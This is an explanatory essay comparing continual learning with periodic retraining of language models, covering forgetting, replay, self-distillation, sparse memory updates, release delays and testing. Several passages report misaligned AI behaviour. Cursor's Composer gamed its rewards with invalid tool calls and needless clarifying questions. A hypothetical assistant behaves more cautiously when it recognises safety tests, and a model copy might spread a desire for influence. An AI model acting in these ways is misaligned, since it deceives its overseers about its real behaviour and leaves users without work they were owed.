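For most jobs, the more pressing question is how much of the necessary knowledge neither notes nor retraining can supply. Notes can hold most local facts. Models may still learn tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't easily state, by training on enough examples, which is how they learn to write natural prose. They can also learn from a rare event if someone has written a good account of it. Patel's view holds only if jobs require a good deal of knowledge that is tacit and also either local or rare, such as an editor's sense of what one particular audience finds funny.

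It could also rest on lessons that are easy to state but hard to notice. One sentence was enough to explain the wholesaler's high regional forecasts, but someone first had to see the pattern and ask why. An assistant that never asked would not have been helped by better storage. Greenblatt's point about judging one's own work applies here, and a smarter model might do better without any change in how it stores experience.

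Patel believes nearly every job requires such knowledge. He says people do a hundred things a day that call for judgement or for context they picked up at work, and that these differ from person to person and day to day. He concludes that no fixed set of skills could automate even one whole job. His conclusion can hold even if most tasks don't depend on local experience. If an assistant can do 90 of the hundred, a person still has to do the other ten, although one person might then do the remaining work of several.

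Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken, citing his colleague Sholto Douglas, argued on Patel's podcast that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on them is easy enough to collect. Patel thinks less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped, because a model might do many subtasks fairly well and still fail as an employee if it couldn't build up context. Neither side measured how much of the work depends on such context, which greatly affects the forecast.

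Patel also expects copies of a model to run out of new things to teach one another. He writes that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, but the millionth might see little that the others had missed. If so, a developer could gather most of the general lessons of consulting from a modest number of copies and pass them on by retraining. The model would still have to learn about each particular client, because experience with other clients can't replace that knowledge.

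In his reply, Greenblatt doubted that learning was the main obstacle for most tasks. He thought ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and a little reinforcement learning would probably fix Patel's podcast tools, and that companies hadn't made this easy to use. In software engineering, he said in June 2025, AI systems still fell short of what a person could do in three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at acting on their own. That was a good reason to rank learning below other obstacles at the time. But models can now do much longer tasks, and in a longer task, more of what a worker needs to know comes up during the work itself.

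## How a trained model's weights can be updated

Greenblatt expects ordinary fine-tuning to fix many of the problems Patel describes, and others expect retraining to spread what models learn at work. Both expectations depend on how well developers can change the weights of a model that already works. A developer can start again from random weights every year or two, or adjust an existing model every few hours. Some experimental models change part of their weights while processing input. Starting again is expensive, but every other method risks damaging old abilities because it changes the weights they depend on.

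### Why new training damages old abilities

A training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples, and nothing in the calculation preserves the model's answers to earlier examples.

Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*. Its output on an old task is *a*, and the right answer is 1. Its output on a new task is *a* + *b*, and the right answer is 3. The loss on each task is the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Training on the old task has left *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the old loss is 0 and the new loss is (1 − 3)² = 4.

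The slope of the new loss is 2(*a* + *b* − 3) = −4 for both weights. With a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.1, one step adds 0.4 to each weight. The new loss falls from 4 to 1.44, but the old loss rises from 0 to 0.16. If the developer keeps training on the new task alone, the network ends up at *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, where the new loss is 0 and the old loss is 1.

The network could have learned both tasks, since *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 gives the right answer to each. Training on a mixture of the two tasks would have produced these weights, and so would changing only *b*, which the old task doesn't use. Mixing in old examples is called replay. Both remedies appear again below, in networks with billions of weights.

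A small step on the new data changes the old loss by about −η × *g*(old) · *g*(new), where η is the learning rate and *g*(old) and *g*(new) are the slopes of the old and new losses. The old loss rises when the product of the slopes is negative. After the first step in the example, the product is −1.92, so the second step raises the old loss further.

When a network gets worse at an earlier task, it often still contains the knowledge it learned for that task. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen cites experiments in which a simple classifier could still extract information about an earlier task from a network's internal layers after the network's performance on that task had dropped. Most of the interference seems to occur near the output, so retraining the last layers can restore an old skill fairly easily.

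Lampinen also thinks researchers overestimated forgetting because they studied small networks. Wider networks forget less, partly because training on different tasks tends to change different weights. Pretrained networks forget less than untrained ones, and this advantage grows with network size. He points out that developers already train language models in stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

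Even if a lost skill is recoverable, someone has to notice the loss and repair it. If an update makes the wholesale company's assistant worse at writing database queries, for example, someone has to find suitable examples to retrain it. Lampinen's argument makes forgetting look easier to fix. It also suggests that the experiments described here may exaggerate how much the largest models would forget, since most of them used models with between 1 and 14 billion weights.

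Preventing forgetting also doesn't guarantee good learning. A network can lose plasticity, meaning that earlier training makes it harder to train later, although Lampinen says common techniques reduce this. He considers language models weakest at cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Without cumulative learning, a model could keep every old skill and still learn each new field almost as slowly as the last.

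### Training from scratch

To train from scratch, a developer combines old and new data and adjusts all the weights from random starting values. The new model has no earlier abilities to lose, and the developer can change the network's design. But the model has to relearn everything the previous one had learned, which takes the compute of a full training run.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured how much training this takes in *TiC-LM* by simulating eleven years of updates. They took 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dating from May 2013 to July 2024, and treated each as one month of data. As a baseline, they trained seven models from scratch, spaced roughly two years apart in the simulation, using a total of 1.16 trillion tokens. At the same rate of about 165 billion tokens per model, training a new model at every snapshot would have taken about 18.8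 trillion tokens.

The high cost of training from scratch encourages developers to retrain infrequently, and a model retrained every two years is out of date for most of that time. Training from scratch also repeats what the previous model had already learned, so a developer who wants to add one software library has to pay to train on the whole web again.

### Continued pretraining with replay

The alternative is to keep the old weights and train them further on new text. Li and colleagues first pretrained a model on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then updated it at each of the other 113 snapshots. Their larger models had 3 billion weights. In the longer runs, which used 440 billion tokens in total, each update used about 2.9 billion. All the weights could change, but the best peak learning rate for the updates was about a thirtieth of the one used in pretraining.

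The researchers compared runs that trained only on the current month's text with runs that also included earlier months. Some of the latter spent half of each update on the current month and divided the rest equally among all earlier months, while others gave every month so far an equal share. The researchers measured each model's average prediction error on unseen web pages and subtracted the error of a model trained from scratch on all the months, so lower numbers are better. In the results below, the runs that replayed earlier months also lowered the peak learning rate from month to month.

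| Method (3 billion weights) | Total training tokens | Excess error, current month | Excess error, earlier months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| Half new, half replayed | 440 billion | 0.016 | −0.002 |
| Equal share for every month | 440 billion | 0.050 | −0.003 |
| From scratch every two years or so | 1.16 trillion | 0.037 | −0.003 |

Training on new text alone gave the best results on the current month and the worst on earlier ones. When half of the training text was replayed from earlier months, the model did almost as well as the from-scratch series on old text and better on current text, with 2.6 times less computation. Giving every month an equal share worked badly for current text because the newest month's share kept shrinking, to less than 1% by the last update.

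The figure of 2.6 understates the saving for a developer who wants frequent updates, because it compares 114 updated models with only seven trained from scratch. Training a model from scratch every month would have taken about 43 times as many tokens as updating. However, the final from-scratch model needed only 220 billion tokens, and it performed better than updated models trained on the same number. Continued pretraining therefore saves tokens when a developer wants a long series of models, but it isn't necessarily the best way to produce a single model.

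Replay can also make a model worse on current material. On the documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, the excess error on current versions was −0.002 without replay, 0.032 with half replay and 0.119 with equal shares. Much of the replayed text came from before PyTorch existed. For NumPy, a much older library, replay reduced the excess error from 0.070 to 0.038, though training from scratch did better, at 0.008. Ideally, a developer would choose a different mixture for each subject. Li and colleagues found no method that beat training from scratch on everything.

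General ability changed little. On a set of 22 standard tasks, the model trained only on data from May 2013 scored 48.5. After 113 updates with half replay and no month-to-month reduction in the peak learning rate, it scored 50.1, while the model trained from scratch on all the months scored 50.6. For models of this size, eleven years of newer web pages mostly made them more up to date. A developer who updates a model's knowledge every month doesn't necessarily make it much more capable each time.

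How much old data a developer should replay depends partly on how else they could use the computation. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-type models on one language after another, with 100 billion tokens for each. They found that replaying a little old data was a better use of computation than making the model larger, but that making the model larger was better than replaying a lot. They also tested gradient alignment, which favours updates for which the gradients on old and new data agree, so that the product in the rule above is less often negative. This also reduced forgetting, and their version added almost no computation.

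Replay requires the developer to keep the old data, which may be impossible if some of it has to be deleted. Replay also gets harder as a model goes through more kinds of training. A developer who updates a finished assistant has to preserve its pretrained knowledge, its tendency to follow instructions and what it learned from reinforcement learning, and each of these came from different data.

### New post-training on an existing base

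A developer can repeat only the training stages that follow pretraining, using new examples, ratings or practice tasks. This suits companies that don't pretrain large models themselves. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built its coding models Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot had published. Composer 2 came out in March 2026 and Cursor announced Composer 2.5 on 18 May, so it could offer a better coding model after about two months without paying for a new base model.

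The simplest way to update a trained model's weights is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce expert answers word for word. This can cause a lot of forgetting, because an expert's answer may be unlike anything the model would write. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting because the model trains on its own attempts, but it needs a way to score them.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by using one model as both student and teacher. The student receives a question and writes an answer. The teacher receives the same question, along with an expert's answer as an example. For each token the student wrote, the training program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign, then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

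The paper derives the method from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(*p*(student) ÷ *p*(teacher)) over the student's own answers. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.2, that token contributes log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the student less likely to write it. In practice, a version that averages over the teacher's probabilities worked better. The model thus learns to do without the context something it could already do with it.

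This only works if the example improves the teacher's answers. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights answered 42% of the questions correctly without examples and all of them with relevant examples. The teacher also diverged less from the original model than a fine-tuned model did (0.68 against 1.26).

The researchers then trained one model on chemistry questions, then tool use, then medical reasoning. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill deteriorated once training on the next began. With self-distillation, the model kept all three skills and most of its general ability. Three skills are far fewer than a person learns over a career, but the experiment shows that one set of weights can accumulate skills without replay.

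Shenfeld and colleagues also tried to teach the model new facts from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. After further pretraining on the articles, the model gave fully correct answers to only 9% of questions, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers and 89% after self-distillation. The methods differed more on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. On those, further pretraining scored 7%, supervised fine-tuning 80% and self-distillation 98%.

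But the original model scored 91% on the direct questions and 100% on the indirect ones when it had the right article in its context. The test always supplied the right article, which a real search system can't guarantee. Even so, looking up a fact that someone has written down can work at least as well as changing the weights to store it.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse than fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, because the model's in-context learning was too weak, but it beat fine-tuning by four points at 7 billion weights and seven points at 14 billion. It also needs good demonstrations, whereas a deployed assistant would mostly have ordinary user conversations, and the researchers leave learning from those to future work. Some forgetting remained, and the trained models occasionally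 began answers with "Based on the text" when they had no text.

The paper appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2026. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) has since presented a theory of when self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning overwrite old reasoning. The original tests covered only models with up to 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have, so the encouraging improvement with scale may not continue.

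### How often new versions arrive

The time between releases doesn't show which training method produced a model. Anthropic seems to release a new Opus model every six to ten weeks, and Cursor took about as long between Composer 2 and 2.5, which share a base model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median time a model stayed at the top of its capability index was about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. This figure describes the whole industry. If four developers each released a model every 28 weeks and took turns in first place, the leader would change every seven weeks, but a customer of any one developer would wait 28 weeks for an upgrade. A developer can also release many improved models that never reach the top, and the figure doesn't count these.

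Someone who always rents the best model might therefore get a new one every seven weeks. The wholesale company has built its tools around one developer's assistant, so it should look at that developer's releases and data cut-offs instead.

### Reinforcement learning on live use

Cursor updates Composer much more often than it changes the version number. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Cursor first used the approach on Tab, its code-completion model.

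Each cycle begins with Cursor collecting billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software converts their reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether they kept an edit or sent an annoyed reply. The training program then adjusts all the weights to make well-received behaviour more likely. Before release, Cursor uses its own tests to check the new version for serious regressions.

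The short cycle helps training as well as users. Rewards are most informative about the model that earned them, and after a long delay the model being trained may behave quite differently. Jackson and colleagues say that training on old data would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the result by giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. The proportion of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are the company's own figures, reported without error margins or the number of cycles that produced the gains. They are evidence that frequent updates can improve a widely used product a little, but they don't show whether the gains would accumulate over months.

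The model also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail. After Cursor fixed that, Composer learned to avoid penalties for bad code by asking clarifying questions instead of writing any. Its editing rate fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. With a release every five hours, a mistake like this can reach users quickly, although Cursor also gets their complaints soon afterward.

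Composer is the clearest example of a large deployed model that learns from its own use by updating its weights. But Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and requires large batches. One programmer's correction therefore has almost no effect by itself, and a convention that only one company follows would mostly be averaged out. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would help, but each would have less data to learn from.

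The method also needs a heavily used product and fast feedback. Users usually respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work alone for longer, since people will judge a finished job instead of a single edit.

### Changing only a few weights

*Are we in a continual learning overhang* states that no frontier model can store experience in its weights as it works. Research systems can do this on a small scale. One approach is to put new information into weights that older abilities rarely use, like changing only *b* in the example above. This should do less harm to those abilities, and the model could learn a single fact immediately.

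Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested this at Meta on a model with 1.3 billion weights in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. The model looks up only a small number of slots for each token. But some slots are useful for almost any text, and the model still forgot a lot when the researchers updated every slot it looked up for a new fact.

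They therefore scored each slot with a formula from document search:

score = (slot's share of lookups in the new text) × log((*N* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1))

Here *N* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, 1,000 in the main experiments, and *n* is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches used scores 0 however often the new fact uses it, because log 1 = 0. For a slot that only nine of them used, the logarithm is about 4.6. The training program then changed only the 500 slots with the highest scores, or 0.05% of the memory.

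The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They compared this with full fine-tuning and with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train small additions to them. A rank-64 adapter for a 2,048 by 2,048 grid of weights adds about 262,000 trainable numbers, while the grid itself has 4.2 million.

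To measure forgetting, they used a different set of factual questions. Scores fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with adapters and only 11% with the sparse method. The sparse method also learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. These falls are relative to a low starting score, roughly 0.14 out of 1 for the ordinary model. The methods also used different optimisers, the rules that turn slopes into weight changes. With the same optimiser, the sparse method still forgot less, but by a smaller margin.

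A second test used paragraphs from Wikipedia, with an update after each one. All three methods reached the same accuracy on questions about the paragraphs, and the sparse method again forgot less. Both tests involved facts, which a search system could have looked up. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, and hope the method will eventually help agents improve at skills like coding, where it is less clear what to search for.

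The original model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining, which was a practical obstacle to using the method. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already pretrained models. These models adapted quickly with little forgetting, whereas fully fine-tuned models learned little and became much worse at mathematical reasoning. This supports the original result and makes the method easier to adopt, but it is still a test of factual learning, and on some tasks better retention came at the expense of learning.

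### Weights that change while the model reads

As an ordinary language model runs, its working memory, the context, changes with every token, while its weights stay fixed. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google researchers, proposes a model called Hope, which has blocks of weights that update at different speeds between these two extremes. One block might change every thousand tokens and another every hundred thousand.

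The fast blocks adapt and forget quickly, while the slow ones keep knowledge longer. If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still store it and can transfer it back. Only the blocks due for an update change at any moment, which limits the computation needed.

For the main continual learning tests, the researchers converted Llama models with about 3 and 8 billion weights into Hope models and pretrained them on another 15 billion tokens. They then gradually introduced new categories of text, such as 77 kinds of banking query. Hope classified them more accurately than an ordinary Llama model that had the same extra pretraining and learned the categories in context. It also beat elastic weight consolidation, an older method that slows changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

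Hope did less well at finding exact details in long texts. In one test with several items hidden in 16,000 tokens, a standard transformer (the usual design for language models) found 61.4% and Hope found 14.8%. A variant of Hope that kept the transformer's attention mechanism, which can look back at every earlier token, found 60.8%. Compressing experience into weights apparently loses details that are easy to find if the model keeps the text, so a model should probably have both kinds of memory.

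Changing weights during a session doesn't necessarily make Hope a continual learner either. In one version of the design, the faster blocks return to their starting values when the context ends. Anything they learned is then lost, as in ordinary in-context learning, unless it has already reached a slower block.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) addresses this transfer by adding periods in which Hope moves recent lessons into more lasting memory. In one experiment, the model learned to translate two unfamiliar languages in turn. Ordinary in-context learning worked for one language at a time but largely failed after the second. Hope retained more with each added stage of consolidation, and with three stages it almost matched its single-language results. The experiment covered only two languages, but it measured retention after further learning, which long-context tests often omit.

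### When new weights break old memories

An update that preserves every skill can still make memories stored outside the weights unreliable. For example, an assistant might save its experience as lists of numbers taken from its internal layers, which are more compact than text. Only a network that represents things in the same way can use those numbers correctly. After enough training, the network may represent a concept such as "cancelled order" differently, so it may fail to find a memory of one or may misread it.

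The more a system changes its weights, the harder it is to keep such memories usable. It could re-encode all of them after each update, but that takes longer as the store grows, and repeated re-encoding can introduce errors. Or it could freeze the part of the network that reads and writes memories and let the rest change around it. Human memory may involve a similar compromise. This is speculative, but it might help explain why an unused skill gets rusty and then returns after a little practice.

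A company that periodically retrains its model has another reason to keep experience as text. A new model can usually still use the old notes, but the company would have to rebuild saved internal states for each new base model and train any lessons stored in the old weights into the new ones.

A company that re-encoded its whole memory after every model update would do so about 235 times in seven weeks if updates came every five hours, compared with once if it waited seven weeks for a new model. Small updates probably wouldn't require a full rebuild each time, but someone would have to check. Text notes also need some checking, because a new model may interpret an instruction such as "Use the usual method for returns" to mean a different method from the one used by the model that wrote it.

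## Which effects of continual learning retraining reproduces

An assistant that learned on the job would benefit the wholesale company in five ways, and retraining supplies some of these benefits much better than others. The assistant would keep up with the outside world, become more skilled in general, know the company's own data and habits, improve over the course of a long project, and use early lessons to discover later ones.

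The table compares three ways to get each benefit. Its judgements about weight updates are mostly predictions, because researchers have tested these updates mainly on small models and short tasks.

| Effect | Retraining alone | Retraining plus notes | Weight updates within a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current world knowledge | Yes, but months late | Yes, if the assistant can also look up recent facts | Yes, though search is better for exact figures |
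| General skill | Yes, usually better than one deployment could | Little extra | Small gains from one customer's limited data |
| Local knowledge | Only what is public | Most of what someone can write down | Possibly also habits that are hard to state |
| Skill at one long task | Only if the task lasts much longer than the delay | Partly, where notes can express the lessons | Yes, if the system can learn from few examples |
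| Lessons that build on one another | Very slowly | Quickly, where a note is enough to find the next lesson | Quickly, if the updates are reliable |

### World knowledge and general skill

Facts about the world suit retraining because they are public and many stay true for years. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported in November 2026 on a test of how well further training can teach a model the news. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including one in which Brazil wins the 2034 World Cup, so the answers could not be in any model's existing training data. Their method, Synapse, uses one language model to write articles, questions and sample answers about these events, then trains another model on them.

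With Synapse, a Llama 3.1 model answered 73.67% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternative methods. The advantage was largest on questions that required connecting several events. But the updated models sometimes got exact numbers wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed. Looking these up in a database worked better, and the researchers suggest combining Synapse with database lookup. They haven't yet tried Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

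The wholesale company would lose little by relying on the same combination. Its assistant can read the documentation for March's new software library until a later version of the assistant has been trained on the library.

For general skill, retraining is usually better than learning within one deployment, because a developer can train on millions of tasks from many fields, while a single company's records cover a narrow range of problems. The exception is skill at working with people. Jackson and colleagues say that the person directing a coding agent is much harder to simulate than the computer the agent uses, and that models built to imitate users introduce their own errors. A developer that trained only in simulations would therefore miss some of what an assistant could learn from its users. Cursor avoids this by training on real sessions.

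### What only one organisation knows

The assistant can learn from a one-line note that the wholesaler records amounts in cents, and notes may also be enough for some things that are hard to state. Patel complained that a model picks up his writing style during a session and loses it by the next. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, calls this a "Skill Issue" and says Patel could put far more work into his tools than he has.

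He is probably right about style. The model learned Patel's preferences from text in its context window, so loading the same text into a new session should restore most of what it learned. A short summary loses the effect because it leaves out the examples. Patel could keep a file of fifty paragraphs, each before and after his corrections, and wouldn't have to explain what makes the corrected ones better. This works for anything a model has learned in context, as long as the examples fit, but it doesn't help with skills the model couldn't learn that way.

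Some companies prefer to change the model's weights. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees whose customers connect an openly available model to their work applications, collect data on its performance and retrain it automatically. Harvey and Rogo use the service to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation. The article gives no measurements, so it is evidence that companies want this kind of retraining more than that it works. Harvey and Rogo also sell to whole professions and probably have much more data than one wholesaler does.

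### How long a lesson takes to come back

Suppose a developer has a data cut-off every 60 days and releases each version 90 days after its cut-off. These figures are only illustrative. A lesson that arises just before a cut-off reaches users 90 days later, and one that arises just after it takes 150 days. If lessons arise evenly over the update interval *T*, and the release delay is *D*, the average wait is:

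*T* ÷ 2 + *D* = 30 + 90 = 120 days

With periodic retraining, new events can take months to reach a released model's weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists training data up to January 2026 and a release date of 9 June, more than four months later. Fable 5.1 had data up to June and came out on 1 September. If both cut-offs fell on the last day of the month, they were 150 days apart, and Fable 5.1 came out 63 days after the second. An event between the two cut-offs therefore took an average of 138 days to reach the weights of a released Fable model, with 75 days before the second cut-off and 63 days after it.

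Anthropic's other releases didn't always bring newer knowledge. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists the same January cut-off for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Its *Models overview* later lists a June 2026 cut-off for all four models in the line-up. Fable 5.2 also has that cut-off, so if it was released on 9 November, the newest model still had no training data about events on 1 July, 131 days earlier.

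In the illustrative case, halving the update interval would shorten the average wait by 15 days, while halving the release delay would shorten it by 45 days. A developer that wants lessons to reach users sooner should therefore mainly shorten the time between collecting data and releasing the model.

The wait matters most when a project is short. Suppose the company's assistant spends 180 days moving the accounts to a new system, learns at a steady rate, and sends every lesson to the developer. With a wait of 120 days, only the lessons from the first 60 days come back before the project ends, and the assistant can use them only for whatever time is left. If every lesson is equally useful on each day the assistant has it, the project gets this share of the benefit of learning immediately:

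(1 − wait ÷ project length)² = (1 − 120 ÷ 180)² = 1/9, or about 11%

For a five-year project, the share would be about 87%. Retraining can therefore come close to learning on the job over a long career but not over a six-month assignment. Notes can make up much of the difference because the assistant can use them the next day. The developer's next model may also handle the next company's move better if the two projects are similar enough. That doesn't help with tasks that are both rare and impossible to replay.

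### When each lesson depends on the last

Delays add up when lessons have to come in a fixed order. Suppose a model can discover each of ten lessons only once the previous one is in its weights. Even if it discovers every lesson immediately, and a data cut-off always falls on the same day, the tenth lesson reaches the weights no sooner than:

10 × *D* = 10 × 90 = 900 days

With cut-offs fixed at 60-day intervals, it would take longer. If the first lesson makes the cut-off on day 0, it is included in the version released on day 90. The second lesson then has to wait for the cut-off on day 120 and is included in the version released on day 210. Each further lesson takes another 120 days, so all ten take 90 + 9 × 120 = 1,170 days. A system that reliably updated its weights every night could learn them in ten days.

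The delay depends on how many lessons must be learned in sequence, not on the total number. Ten unrelated lessons could all go into the next version. One training run can also teach a whole series if people have already worked it out and written it down.

If the current model can use a lesson from its notes to find the next one, it doesn't have to wait for a new release between them. The wholesaler's assistant might learn that amounts are in cents, notice that one customer's orders still look far too small, and find that this customer pays in another currency. It could write down each discovery and finish the same afternoon. If notes were enough for eight of ten lessons, only two release delays would remain, totaling at least 180 days.

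Notes in a model's context don't help if the model can't understand them, and Byrnes expects this to happen with new concepts. He predicts that a model trained without any linear algebra would fail his test even if its context included the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing the matrix. If he is right, a model could work through a series of new concepts only as fast as someone changed its weights.

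A commenter on his post suggests doing that by having the model learn as much as it can in context, use it to write training data, and train on that data before starting again. Byrnes answers that any continual learning would then come from the program that runs the training. That description is reasonable, but the resulting system would still build on its own discoveries, with a delay set by the length of each round.

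Another commenter points to Doc-to-LoRA, a method that the company Sakana published in February 2026. It uses one network to turn new information into a small set of additional weights for another, without a separate training run. This could cut the delay to almost nothing. Byrnes doesn't consider it real continual learning, and inserting information quickly is easier than building ten new concepts on top of one another. Such chains of concepts are probably rare in a wholesaler's office but may be common in research.

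### What a shorter interval leaves out

Some people argue that retraining becomes identical to continual learning if the time between models shrinks to an hour. They are right about delay, provided that the time needed to release each model shrinks too. If the update interval and the release delay are both one hour, a lesson takes an average of an hour and a half to reach a released model. With hourly cut-offs and a release delay of 90 days, it still takes about 90 days.

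Frequent training also doesn't give the developer access to the wholesaler's records, and even with access, the feedback can come late. If the assistant forecasts next month's orders, about 720 hourly updates would pass before the actual figures arrived. The training program would then have to connect those figures to the forecast and work out the cause of any error.

Shorter intervals also contain less experience. Cursor collects billions of tokens for each update because user feedback is noisy. An assistant that does ten tasks a day, of 500,000 tokens each, produces 5 million tokens a day and needs 200 days to produce a billion. A hundred such assistants would need two days. If a training method could learn as much from a thousandth of the data, one assistant would produce enough for five updates a day. Hourly retraining would need this kind of sample efficiency to match a person who learns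 from one mistake, and shortening the interval doesn't provide it.

When the data, the feedback and an efficient method are all available, there may be no useful difference between frequent retraining and continual learning. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, excludes new version releases from continual learning because they lack "continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience". But its definition allows a system to learn centrally, by updating one model for all its users. A system that automatically trained on users' sessions every hour would probably qualify, while hourly releases of a model prepared by hand would not.

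### Learning from everyone at once

Retraining has an advantage over an individual learner because a single update can carry lessons from millions of sessions to every copy of a model. If a mistake comes up once in 100,000 cases, a person who handles 20 cases a day, 250 days a year, would meet it about once in 20 years. A model that handles a million cases a day would meet it ten times a day. After one successful update every copy could avoid it, whereas people have to teach each new colleague separately.

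Sharing can also spread problems. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* warns that if one copy of a model develops a desire for influence, shared memories or weight updates could pass it to the others.

Pooling requires users' consent. Anthropic trains some models partly on user data, but Samaa TV's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the company will keep traffic to its Mythos-class models for up to 30 days and will not train on it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also requires customers to accept 30 days of retention for safety monitoring. Even if customers did agree to training, the developer might delete the record of a forecast or a contract negotiation after 30 days, before anyone knew how it had turned out.

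Confidentiality is another obstacle. A model trained on the records of two competing wholesalers might reveal one company's prices to the other. The developer could remove names and figures first, but this would preserve general lessons better than local ones. Any company can benefit from the advice to check whether a sales office enters orders too early, and that advice reveals little about its source. Removing the figures from a price list, however, makes it useless. Pooling therefore works best for the lessons that other customers can use anyway.

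Customers also want different things. Suppose 60% want returns in a separate column and 40% want the assistant to subtract returns from sales. If the model can't tell which kind of customer it has, it gets the most approval by always using a separate column, which disappoints the other 40% however often the developer retrains it. A note about the customer's preference lets the model choose the right format immediately.

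The developer could instead give every customer a separate set of weights, but that would be expensive. If a model has a trillion one-byte weights, 10,000 full copies would need 10,000 terabytes of storage. Running them would also be less efficient, because each time a chip read weights from memory, it could use them for only one customer's requests. Low-rank adapters would reduce the problem. If each one were 1% of the size of the model, 10,000 adapters would need 100 terabytes, and all customers could still share the original weights.

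Notes and long contexts also use memory. Baseten (2026) points out that the KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the context and can take up more memory than the model's weights. It concludes that systems which learn continuously will have to store knowledge in weights and specialise. Baseten sells services for running customised models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but long contexts do require the extra memory. An adapter might use less memory for a large body of stable knowledge that nearly every request uses. Notes are better for information that changes, such as the wholesaler's table structure, which changed in April.

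### Testing a system that keeps changing

A system that learns during use would be harder to test than a series of retrained models, even if the two were equally capable. Users of a retrained model get the same weights that the testers examined, but a system that changes in use may no longer match its test results a month later.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this could happen to a coding assistant without anyone attacking it. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with the assistant for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Users who object to its refusals usually have good reasons, so it learns to give in more often. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than with ordinary users. It could forget its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything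 else.

These examples are hypothetical, but ordinary training has produced similar side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began talking about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "nerdy" personality. They also cite experiments in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way made it misbehave more broadly.

Storing lessons in notes doesn't avoid the problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues model the probabilities of a system's outputs as depending on the user's input and the system's internal state, which includes its memories and weights. In a frozen system that state never changes, so a test result for a given input stays valid. A new note changes the state just as a weight update does. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* argues that once a system has the equivalent of several months of memories, testers may be unable to recreate realistic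 conditions before release. The system might also learn, while in use, the dangerous material that its developer had removed from the training data.

Retraining plus notes therefore keeps only part of the testing advantage. The weights are still the ones the testers saw, and people can read the notes and delete harmful ones. But nobody tested the model together with the notes it has after six months at the wholesaler. Only a system without notes keeps the full advantage, but it would serve the company worst.

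Continual learning could also produce many more model versions than frequent retraining. An update every five hours makes about 1,750 versions a year, and Cursor can run automatic tests on each. If 10,000 customers each had a model that changed daily, there would be 3.65 million versions a year. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) expects at least as many models as users. He argues that continual learning would make audits before release less useful, as well as laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan says that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, unchanging base model.

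Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that if Google built sleep periods like Hope's into a product, the model's knowledge would change on a schedule that nobody outside Google could see.

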